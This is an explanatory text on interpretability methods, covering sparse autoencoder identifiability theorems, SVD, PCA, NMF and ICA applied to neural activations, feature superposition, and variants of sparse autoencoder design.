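Two SAEs can have the same feature directions and still decompose an input into different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves this using a dictionary with four directions in one plane, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The vector (3, 3) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 3 times (0, 1). It is also √5 times (2, 1)/√5 plus √5 times (1, 2)/√5. Both decompositions are exact and have an L0 of 2, but they share no features.

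Suppose a dictionary of this kind has four directions in a single plane, and the data use that plane. Then for any continuous encoder (the part of an SAE that computes the coefficients), there is another continuous encoder that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to dictionaries with the restricted isometry property, which rules out four directions in a single plane.

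Nobody can check the property for every combination in a large dictionary, so the paper proposes an approximate version. Take two random inputs, list every feature that is active in either, and require the inequality to hold for coefficients on those features only. Combinations that never occur don't matter. Under the following conditions, two SAEs have nearly the same directions and coefficients, up to order and sign:

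- Both reconstruct almost every vector with an error below some small ε.
- Both satisfy the approximate property.
- For any two features, there are pairs of inputs that share only one of them, and pairs with one feature in each input and nothing in common.
- Within each combination that occurs, the coefficients vary freely enough to fill a region of full dimension, instead of lying on a line or a surface.

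The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as ε does. The last condition replaces an earlier one that was too weak. The researchers found this when they rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

This theorem gives only statistical identifiability, and the researchers say they can't claim to recover the true features. Real SAEs also don't come close to the limit of zero error. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 15% to 18% of the vectors' squared length. The researchers also estimated how far directions that are active together are from perpendicular, by averaging the squared differences between 1 and the ratios that equal 1.6 and 0.4 for cat and happy. This measure would be 0.36 for those two features. It was 0.183 for a standard SAE and 0.114 for one trained to keep it low.

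### Rival dictionaries of other sizes

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of features and the same limit on how many are active. In a real network we know neither number. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let both vary. They assume that every activation vector is an exact nonnegative combination of at most s of k true features. They also require the true dictionary and any rival to satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry inequality, so that neither has ambiguous coefficients.

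They also assume that the data are rich. Every combination of s features has to occur, with coefficients varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Under these conditions, they proved the following:

- A rival with the same size and the same limit on active features is the true dictionary in a different order.
- No rival of any size can describe every input with fewer than s active features.
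- A rival with fewer than k directions needs at least 2s active features for some inputs.

Larger dictionaries that are no sparser remain possible. The hardest step was to show that a smaller dictionary needs at least 2s active features. The proof considers an alternative dictionary that uses fewer than 2s and links each true direction to the alternative directions needed to build it. It then shows that every group of true directions is linked to at least as many alternative directions as there are true directions in the group. Each true direction can therefore be matched to a different alternative direction, so the alternative dictionary can't be smaller.

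Peng and colleagues illustrate the result with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person would have to add a second word meaning "no sidewalk", when the single word "tree" would have been enough.

This is consistent with the example of coloured shapes, where a dictionary of combinations such as "red square" needed one active feature instead of two. The data in that example weren't rich, since no object was both red and blue, and the colour and shape coefficients were always equal. If an object could be strongly red and only faintly square, the vectors for red squares would fill part of a plane, and a single "red square" direction could no longer reproduce them.

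Richness is a strong assumption to make about language. Some features exclude each other, since a token can't be both "the" and "dog", and many other combinations are too strange to occur. Peng and colleagues don't treat the theorem as proof that the true features exist. They acknowledge that, given how often SAEs disagree, some might count its strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. They explain the disagreement by arguing that real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and recover the most common ones first.

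### What an SAE finds at its optimum

Even if only one sparse decomposition is correct, an SAE may not find it. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing the activation vector, not for recovering the true coefficients, which are unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyzes a simplified SAE that uses the same directions to read features and to rebuild the vector, and has no penalty for large coefficients. The paper assumes that features occur independently and that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Under these assumptions, one of the solutions that reconstruct the vector best has exactly the true directions, but it can still get the coefficients wrong.

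For example, take three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). Taking dot products and applying ReLU, the SAE computes coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These rebuild the vector perfectly, but the second feature, originally the strongest, now has a smaller coefficient than the first, and the third is missing. No method could recover the original coefficients from this vector alone, because it would be the same whenever the second coefficient exceeds the third by 0.2. With three directions 120 degrees apart and coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE computes 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the three features.

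The paper proves that an SAE can recover the true features exactly, but only under narrow conditions. The probability that each feature is active must approach zero, so that practically every nonzero input contains just one feature. The SAE must have at least as many latents as there are features, and no two feature directions can have a positive dot product. If the number of latents equals the number of features, this solution is also the only optimal one, apart from the order of the latents.

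The condition on dot products is restrictive, because a d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions with no positive dot products between them. For the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, that is 1,536 directions, far fewer than the 4,096 in the SAEs described above. The theorem also doesn't cover cat and happy, whose dot product is 0.6. Shi and colleagues caution that results like these identify failures in particular models and don't show that every trained dictionary has them. By the same reasoning, the recovery theorem gives little assurance about SAEs trained on real networks.

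### Features that occur together

Real activations break several of these conditions. The reconstruction errors suggest that they aren't exact sums of a few features, and no dataset could contain every combination of features. Levine emphasizes a different problem, that features co-occur. Peng and colleagues found many cases of this when they trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. By checking which latents were active together, they identified 114,762 parent-child pairs, such as "food" and "potatoes".

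In the worst case, two features always appear together. If the coefficients of cat and happy were always in the same ratio, their combined vectors would all lie on a single line, along a weighted sum of the two directions. If the ratio varied, the vectors would fill part of a plane, but almost every text would need two coefficients whichever pair of directions we chose, so sparsity would give no reason to prefer cat and happy to any other pair.

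Dependence in one direction is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that every happy text also mentions cats, although some texts about cats aren't happy. Write f₁ and f₂ for the cat and happy directions and c₁ and c₂ for their coefficients. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any number λ,

c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ = (c₁ + λc₂)f₁ + c₂(f₂ − λf₁).

If λ is positive, the new coefficients are never negative, and they are zero for exactly the same texts as the old ones. With λ = 0.6, the new second direction is (0, 0.8), which lies along the vertical axis. The text with coefficients 2 and 5, whose activation vector is (5, 4), can then be written as 5 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). So the coordinate axes are exactly as sparse as the true features. We can learn from the data when happy is active, but not its direction. A few happy texts without cats would make the true features sparser than the axes, since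 each of those texts would need one true feature but both axes.

Most features that co-occur do so with some exceptions, and whether a dictionary can separate them depends on whether those exceptions are varied enough. Levine lists the general question as an open problem: given how features overlap and how often they occur together, when does every best-fitting dictionary recover the true directions, and when does it merge some of them? Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, partly answers this by deriving a condition that the features of any optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The condition applies to methods that require non-negative coefficients and minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of those coefficients.

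For cat and happy, the condition concerns the texts without cats. If happy's coefficient is zero in at least some texts, the cosine similarity of 0.6 between the two directions means that the texts without cats must include some where happy's coefficient is at most 40% of its overall average, and some where it is at least 40%. The same must hold with the roles reversed. Sparse, independent features easily meet this condition, since happy is usually absent from texts without cats but is sometimes strong in them. Even highly correlated features can meet it if each sometimes takes very low and very high values while the other is zero.

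The condition fails if every text without cats is very happy, and the method can then reduce its loss by mixing the two directions. The condition also fails if the happy direction is active only when the cat direction is. Happy's coefficient is then zero in every text without cats, which would satisfy the condition only if the two directions were identical.

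## How are features found when there are fewer of them than dimensions?

If a layer has k features and more than k dimensions, its activation vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace of the activation space. In a layer with three dimensions and two features, for example, every activation vector lies on one plane through the origin. Real activations never fit a subspace exactly, but a standard calculation finds the one that fits best. Choosing the k feature directions is harder, and the methods for this case differ mainly in what they require of the directions and coefficients.

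### Singular value decomposition

The simplest aim is to make CF as close to A as possible:

min ‖A − CF‖²

Here C and F can contain any numbers, and ‖A − CF‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and CF. Singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem in three steps.

1. Write A as a product UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular and have length one, and the same goes for V. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which lists nonnegative numbers called singular values, from largest to smallest.
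2. Keep the k largest singular values and the first k columns of U and V.
3. Use the k columns of V as the feature directions, which are the rows of F. Multiply the shortened U and Σ to get the coefficients C.

Each coefficient is then the dot product of an activation vector with a feature direction. Because the directions are perpendicular, the vector's squared length is the sum of a part along them and a part left over, so the k directions that capture the most squared length leave the smallest error.

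The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that no other C and F with k features have a smaller error. Vandaele (2026) notes in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the same choice is also best under every other measure of error that doesn't change when the data is rotated.

Suppose a dataset has two texts, one that is only about a cat and one that is only happy, with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first singular direction is (2, 1)/√5, halfway between the two vectors, and the second is (1, −2)/√5. The squared singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, so the first direction alone accounts for 80% of the total squared length. Adding a second feature makes the fit exact and leaves the first direction unchanged. In general, someone unsure how many features a layer has can add more without changing the ones already found.

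But neither direction is the cat direction or the happy direction. The theorem determines the best subspace, but not the directions within it. SVD returns perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the data they reproduce. This is convenient, but it gives no reason to think the network uses those directions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean activation vector from every row of A, then applies the same procedure. Hänni and colleagues describe this as treating the mean as one feature that is present in every vector. Subtracting the mean can completely change the result. For example, the mean of the cat and happy vectors is (0.8, 0.4), and subtracting it leaves (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4). PCA's first direction is therefore (1, −2)/√5, the direction of the difference between cat and happy, which came last in SVD.

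Both rankings favour common features over rare ones. A feature present in half of all texts, always with coefficient 1, has a variance of 0.25. If it is present in one text in 10,000, its variance is about 0.0001, so PCA will rank it very low even if it matters a great deal when it appears.

### Nonnegative matrix factorisation

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) presents several methods as one factorisation with different constraints. Requiring perpendicular directions gives PCA, and requiring each activation vector to be described by exactly one feature, with coefficient 1, gives k-means clustering. Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the same error as SVD but requires every entry of C and F to be zero or positive.

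Hänni and colleagues give two reasons why this suits layers that end in a ReLU. The activations of such a layer are never negative, so no input could activate a feature alone if its direction had a negative entry. Nonnegative coefficients also fit the idea that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. SVD coefficients can be negative, and it is unclear what a negative amount of a feature such as dog fur would mean.

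The nonnegativity constraint also tends to break data into parts. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) shows this by factoring 2,429 small photographs of faces into 49 features. NMF can only add features together, so they have to be pieces that many faces share, such as eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. SVD can also subtract, so one of its features could be a whole face, with other features removing whatever didn't belong.

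Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best factorisation. Most algorithms hold F fixed and find the best nonnegative C, then hold C fixed and find the best nonnegative F, and repeat. Each step is easy and never increases the error, but the process can stop at a local optimum, where neither step can reduce the error even though a quite different pair of matrices would fit better. Different random starts can therefore give different features.

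Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this difficulty. Vavasis proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (2007) that the problem is NP-hard. Vandaele showed that finding the best fit is NP-hard even with two features. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of the same result a month earlier. With one feature, SVD gives the best fit, because the first singular direction of a nonnegative matrix can always be chosen to have nonnegative entries.

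When k is one, NMF finds (2, 1)/√5 for the cat and happy texts, as SVD does. When k rises to two, SVD adds (1, −2)/√5, but NMF can't, because that direction has a negative entry. NMF also can't keep (2, 1)/√5 and add some other direction, because the cat and happy vectors lie on opposite sides of (2, 1)/√5, and adding nonnegative amounts of one other direction can reach only one side. It has to replace the first direction, for instance by using the cat and happy directions themselves. So with NMF, a wrong guess about the number of features can affect every direction.

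### The AlphaZero study

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and co-workers first trained probes to detect known chess concepts, such as threats and king safety. Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to label, so the team also used NMF, which needs no labels. AlphaZero was a good candidate for NMF because each of its 20 blocks ends in a ReLU, so the blocks' outputs are never negative.

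For each block, NMF turned the 640,000 vectors of 256 numbers from 10,000 positions into 36 feature directions and a table of coefficients. Together, these contain about 23 million numbers, roughly a seventh of the 164 million in the original vectors. The researchers interpreted each feature by drawing its coefficients onto the board for 50 randomly chosen positions. This method assumes that a square's vector describes what is happening around that square, which the architecture makes likely but doesn't guarantee.

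Some features could be interpreted. In the first block, one tracked diagonal moves, but only those of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. Later blocks contained more complete versions. We'd expect this from the architecture, because each step of the computation passes information only between neighbouring squares, so working out a bishop's long move takes several blocks. A feature in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, including the capture of an undefended queen.

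Each of the 20 blocks had 36 features, for a total of 720, and most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained. The researchers suggested that they might have used the wrong number of features, that the vectors might no longer correspond to individual squares, or that some features might be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier ones. They also warned that even a convincing interpretation isn't definitive until someone tests it quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

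Hänni and colleagues describe two similar studies from 2020. Hilton and colleagues applied NMF to a reinforcement learning agent that plays the video game CoinRun. They displayed the parts of the screen where each feature had a high coefficient, and found one feature for coins and another for a character moving right. Alammar applied NMF to the MLP neurons of a language model and coloured each token by its strongest feature. Some features picked out pronouns, auxiliary verbs or words at the beginning of the text.

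NMF can't be applied directly to most current language models, because their residual streams and many of their MLP activations include negative numbers. Researchers therefore use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF), which allows negative entries in the feature directions but not in the coefficients.

### Independent component analysis

Liu and Han (2026) describe FastICA, the standard algorithm for ICA, in *ICA Lens*. The algorithm first whitens the activations, rescaling them to have variance 1 along every principal direction. It then rotates the axes until the coefficients along them are as far from normally distributed as possible.

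Mixing independent variables generally brings them closer to a normal distribution, just as the total of many dice follows a bell curve, so the least normal directions are the best candidates for unmixed features. One measure of non-normality is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and large for a variable that is usually close to its mean but occasionally far from it.

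Suppose that cat and happy are each present in 5% of texts, independently and always at the same strength. Each coefficient has an excess kurtosis of about 15. After whitening, the principal directions lie 45 degrees from both features, and coefficients along them have an excess kurtosis of about 7.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees doubles the excess kurtosis and gives the cat and happy directions. FastICA usually applies the same principle with a different measure that is less sensitive to extreme values.

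Liu and Han found that plain FastICA works badly on language models because a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors and a few components never converge, which makes the fit fail for the whole layer. With a million activation vectors from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, it succeeded on only two. They scaled every vector to length one and accepted a fit once 95% of the components had converged, which raised the number of successful layers to ten. For layers that still failed, they repeatedly halved the number of components.

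### Which directions are easiest to interpret?

An early comparison favoured ICA over PCA and NMF. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) generated images along each direction and judged by eye what changed. In the first layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, they expected to find seven visual properties, such as the angle of an edge or a contrast between green and red. ICA found all seven and PCA found five. In the second layer, ICA again found all seven and PCA six. They left out NMF because it had found none of the three properties of a set of artificial filters. They knew what they were looking for when they judged the images, and they acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias.

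*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison that shaped later work on language models. It scored each direction by how well a description written by a language model predicted the direction's activity on other text. In early layers, SAE latents scored far higher than PCA directions, ICA directions, single coordinates or random directions. The lead shrank in deeper layers, with ICA doing about as well by layer 4 and the SAE barely better than the alternatives in the final layer.

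Researchers have since used PCA and ICA mostly as baselines. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), for example, compares SAE latents with both methods and with random directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and at steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations). But PCA sometimes beat SAEs at locating where a model stores a variable.

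Liu and Han argue that the field dismissed ICA too early, partly because Cunningham and colleagues had used an off-the-shelf version of FastICA. They drew 50 ICA components at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and asked experts to label them. The experts gave confident labels to 127 of the 150. One component responded to the word "after", another to video-game talk and another to descriptions of clinical study protocols. For each of the 127, a second expert then used the label to write prompts that should activate the component and prompts that shouldn't. The results fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other six.

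This shows that most ICA components are readable, but not that they are more readable than other directions, because the experts didn't label PCA directions or SAE latents in the same way. A separate test compared the methods by training classifiers to recognise concepts from only a few coefficients. ICA was competitive with published SAEs and consistently better than PCA. The researchers also removed directions to erase one concept while preserving others. ICA did better than SAEs when they removed a small or medium number of directions, but SAEs caught up at larger numbers.

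Semi-NMF has had similar success. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied it to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with k between 100 and 400. The paper kept only the largest entries of each direction and set the rest to zero, so that each feature was a small group of neurons. These features separated text about a concept from neutral text about as well as features from published SAEs did.

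To test steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while Llama or Gemma continued the words "I think that". Another model rated how well the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions built from labelled examples. However, the test compared all 100 semi-NMF features with 100 latents drawn at random from much larger SAEs. This may have favoured semi-NMF, because a factorisation with only 100 features has to capture prominent patterns, while a random sample of latents will include obscure ones. Semi-NMF also beat SAEs of the same size trained on the same data, which partly answers this concern.

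### Where a few dimensions are enough

These methods are most useful when researchers have already narrowed the question. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies the characters that a language model can play. For each of several hundred roles, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its responses in that role, then applied PCA to the averages. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance. So few directions were enough because averaging cancels most of what is specific to a single response and leaves what the responses in a role have in common.

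The same directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat responses. The remaining variance probably reflects the content and syntax of the text. A layer can therefore contain a low-dimensional "persona space" even though it uses far more dimensions for everything else. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on this approach by using the first three principal components of persona vectors as inputs to probes for deception and sycophancy.

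*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) suggests more broadly that language models can be mapped onto a low-dimensional subspace. In six models with roughly 5,000 dimensions, 30 principal components explained 40% to 90% of the variance in the residual stream. This is weak evidence that the models have few features. The activations came from only one kind of prompt, in which the model learns a task from examples, so many features may never have been active. The researchers also pooled all layers, so some of the variance may be differences between layers. And thousands of rare features could fit into the remaining 10% to 60% of the variance.

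### More features than directions

None of these methods can find more than d independent directions. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features, 120 degrees apart, that appear one at a time and equally often. The activations then vary equally in every direction, so every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good solution for PCA. It returns an arbitrary pair, which can include at most one of the three feature directions.

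Liu and Han describe this as ICA's main limitation. In GPT-2 Small, ICA can return at most 768 components per layer, compared with 98,304 latents in Leask and colleagues' largest SAE. The layer may have many more than 768 features, even if the components ICA finds are readable. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer, to help decide where a larger dictionary is worth training.

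### Choosing k

Even if a layer has fewer features than dimensions, the data don't determine the number of features, k. If the activations were exact sums of 36 independent features, the 37th singular value would be zero, and we would know that k is 36. But real activations vary at least a little in almost every direction, so the error of the best fit with k features keeps falling as k rises.

Gillis lists the usual ways to choose the number of directions. Researchers try several values and keep whichever works best for their purpose (as McGrath and co-workers did), look for a point where the singular values drop sharply, or rely on an expert's estimate. They can also fix the share of variance to explain, but then they have to choose that share. *The Assistant Axis* counts the directions needed to explain 70% of the variance, while an earlier study that Hänni and colleagues describe kept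 enough to explain 99%.

With SVD and PCA, a poor choice of k does little harm, because changing k adds or removes directions and leaves the others the same. With NMF and semi-NMF, k affects what the features mean. Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to text about units of time, then again to the resulting features with smaller and smaller values of k. Separate features for individual days merged into broader ones, such as one for the weekend. Increasing k lowers the error, while decreasing it makes the features more general, but we can't determine from either whether the network itself represents Saturday separately or only the weekend as a whole.

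## How are features found when there are more of them than dimensions?

To recover features in superposition, researchers look for a large dictionary of directions such that each activation vector is a combination of only a few of them. This makes sense only if a layer can represent as many features as the dictionary contains.

### How many features fit in a layer?

Nearly perpendicular directions are easy to find. Suppose we build a direction by tossing a coin for each of its d entries, writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. Every such direction has length one, and the dot product of two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.036 when d is 768. When there are far more directions than dimensions, no arrangement can do much better on average, because random directions almost reach the lower bound that Shi and colleagues give for the sum of squared dot products among k directions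 of length one.

Small overlaps add up when several features are active. Garg and colleagues use random directions to work out how many dimensions are enough for linear probes. Suppose at most s features are active, their coefficients lie between −1 and 1, and any two directions have a dot product of at most μ in absolute value. If we read a feature by taking the dot product with its own direction, each other active feature adds an error of at most μ, so the total error is at most sμ. To keep the error below ε, μ should be no more than about ε/s. Random choice can produce k directions with overlaps this small once the number of dimensions, d, exceeds about 4s² ln k / ε². About 22,000 dimensions are therefore enough for a million features with at most ten active at a time and errors below 0.5. If s and ε stay fixed, doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of features that fit.

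The proof that linear probes can't do much better has to allow for probes that differ from the feature directions. If there are too few dimensions, every large group of features contains a pair that interfere. There must then be many interfering pairs, so at least one probe picks up interference from 2s other features. At least s of those features push the probe's reading the same way, so an input that contains those s features gives a badly wrong reading.

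Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe hardly helps. The probes still need far more dimensions than a decoder that can search for a sparse combination of features that explains the whole vector. Almost the same lower bound on dimensions applies even if each feature is either present or absent and the probe only has to tell which.

These results guarantee accuracy for every possible combination of s features, but typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. The interference terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so with 768 dimensions and ten active features of strength 1, the error is about 0.11. A ReLU can also greatly reduce the average error. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. If each is independently present in 5% of inputs, always at the same strength, the best linear readout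 explains only half the variance of each feature. A ReLU readout explains about 95%, because it is wrong only when both are present.

### From images to language models

Finding an unknown dictionary from sparse data is called dictionary learning, and is much older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces it to the idea in neuroscience that the brain represents information with only a few active signals at a time. In 1996, Olshausen and Field broke natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns and found that the patterns matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

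Classical algorithms such as K-SVD alternate between two steps:

1. Hold the directions F fixed and find a sparse list of coefficients for each vector.
2. Hold the coefficients C fixed and adjust the directions to reduce the remaining error.

The first step, finding the best coefficients with at most s of them active, is NP-hard, so researchers use approximations. Basis pursuit replaces the number of active coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to minimise. Matching pursuit adds one direction at a time, choosing the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet explained.

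Researchers later applied the same idea to language. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) worked on sparse, overcomplete word vectors, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) studied how the vector for an ambiguous word relates to its separate senses (both cited in Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*). In 2021, Yun and colleagues used dictionary learning on transformer activations.

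At the end of 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features. This became the standard method after Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied it to language models in 2023. Bricken et al. trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million of those 34 million were ever active.

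Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before choosing the SAE. They chose it partly because they needed a method that could scale to 8 billion activation vectors, and partly because they worried that classical methods might be too powerful. A network can't solve an NP-hard problem between one layer and the next, so an algorithm that searches hard enough might recover features that the network can't use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so it should find roughly the features that the network can use. This argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated it without testing it.

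### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE turns an activation vector a into a list of coefficients c, and then turns the coefficients back into an approximation ã of the original vector:

c = ReLU(aW + b)

ã = cF

1. The encoder takes the dot product of a with one column of W for each latent, and adds that latent's bias from b.
2. The ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which leaves the coefficients c.
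3. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its latent's direction, a row of F with length one, and adds up the results.

Many SAEs also subtract a fixed vector from a at the start and add it back at the end. Training adjusts W, b and F together by gradient descent to reduce the average over all activation vectors of

‖a − ã‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m)

where m is the number of latents. The squared error keeps the coefficients tied to the data. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it stops the encoder from inventing sparse labels that don't preserve the original activation. But it does nothing to select the right directions. An SAE with 2d latents could rebuild every vector perfectly by using each coordinate axis and its opposite.

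The other term, called an L1 penalty, discourages the use of many latents. Researchers would prefer to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but a small change in a positive coefficient leaves that number the same, so gradient descent can't use it to find which changes would help. The L1 penalty instead falls steadily as a coefficient shrinks towards zero. Researchers have to choose λ, the number that sets the balance between the two terms, without knowing the true features.

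The directions must have length one. Otherwise, halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

Even with this rule, the penalty makes the coefficients too small, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose a vector contains one feature with coefficient t, and the SAE has found the feature's direction. The loss for a coefficient c is (t − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = t − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a true coefficient of 2 becomes 1.8, and any below 0.2 becomes zero.

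Some latents stop activating during training. These dead latents waste space in the dictionary, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they make up 10% to 50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### Three directions in a plane

In the earlier example, three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If an SAE has learned them exactly, uses the same directions in its encoder, and has no bias, then, as before, the encoder gives the correct coefficients (2, 0, 0) for the input 2f₁, but gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for f₁ + f₂ instead of (1, 1, 0).

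The SAE reconstructs the first input exactly but the second at only half its size. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) would have reconstructed the second input exactly and been just as sparse.

Whatever its weights, an encoder of this form cannot give the correct output for every single feature and every pair, even though the dictionary is perfect. The latent for f₁ would have to output 1 for f₁, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ + f₃. Adding f₂ or f₃ could not change its output, so its weights would have to be perpendicular to both. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent with zero weights gives the same output whether or not f₁ is present.

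Repeating the process would work. After one pass, the remainder of f₁ + f₂ is 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂. Encoding this remainder and adding the result gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), another pass gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and so on towards (1, 1, 0). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* lists the simple encoder as one of three obstacles to getting consistent results from SAEs. It cites work by Gregor and LeCun, who needed a special recurrent network to predict good sparse coefficients, even when the dictionary was known and they had correct answers to train on.

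The signs of the coefficients also matter. In this example, f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃, so if we allow negative coefficients, (0, 0, −1) reconstructs the input with one active feature instead of the two in (1, 1, 0). We can't tell from the vector alone whether it contains f₁ and f₂ or a negative amount of f₃. Most SAEs exclude the second possibility by not allowing negative coefficients.

When a quantity can vary in both directions along a line, an SAE with nonnegative coefficients needs two latents that point opposite ways to represent it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs, which can cut their capacity in half. The paper instead uses AbsTopK, which keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones.

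### Other ways to impose sparsity

Most newer SAEs have the same basic structure but choose the active latents differently. Suppose an SAE has four latents, and the encoder's values before the ReLU are 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 for token A, and 2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for token B.

| Variant | What it limits | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty (here with a bias of −1) | The sum of the coefficients, through a penalty | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
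| TopK (here keeping 2) | The number of active latents for each vector | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK (here averaging 2) | The average number of active latents in a batch | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU (here with a threshold of 1) | The number of active latents, through a penalty | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK lets the researcher set L0 directly, and it avoids shrinkage because it doesn't change the values it keeps. It also has no λ to tune, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends it when computing power is limited. But it uses the same number of latents for every token, so in the table it drops a strong latent for token A and keeps a weak one for token B. To keep latents from dying, the team that introduced TopK for language models trained dead latents to predict the part of the activation that the others had missed, and initialized the encoder as a copy of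 the dictionary. According to Shi and colleagues, as many as 90% of latents in very large SAEs died without such measures, compared with 7% of the 16 million in the GPT-4 SAE.

BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. After training, researchers replace this rule with a single fixed threshold so that a token's coefficients don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

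JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay the same, whereas a negative bias would reduce every value. Training penalises the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The earlier gated SAE also separates whether a latent is active from how large its coefficient is, using a different calculation for each.

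Gated SAEs often needed about half as many active latents as standard ones for the same reconstruction quality. Most of this gain came from better directions, and a small part from removing shrinkage. But in a blind comparison, people found the latents from the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct best at a given sparsity, but warns that such gains don't reliably lead to better results when SAEs are used for other tasks. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to which variant has found better features.

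Two other variants change more than the activation rule. A Matryoshka SAE selects latents as BatchTopK does, but arranges them in nested groups, such as the first thousand, the first four thousand and the whole dictionary. Each group must reconstruct the activations without the later latents. The early latents therefore have to cover broad patterns, including the parts that more specialised latents could otherwise cover. In Gemma 2 2B, the nesting lowered explained variance by about two percentage points at the same sparsity.

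*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced the matching pursuit SAE, which replaces the single-pass encoder with a fixed number of greedy steps. At each step, it chooses the direction that best fits what remains of the activation, then subtracts the component along that direction. The new remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. As *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, the reconstruction therefore improves with every step, which other SAEs don't guarantee.

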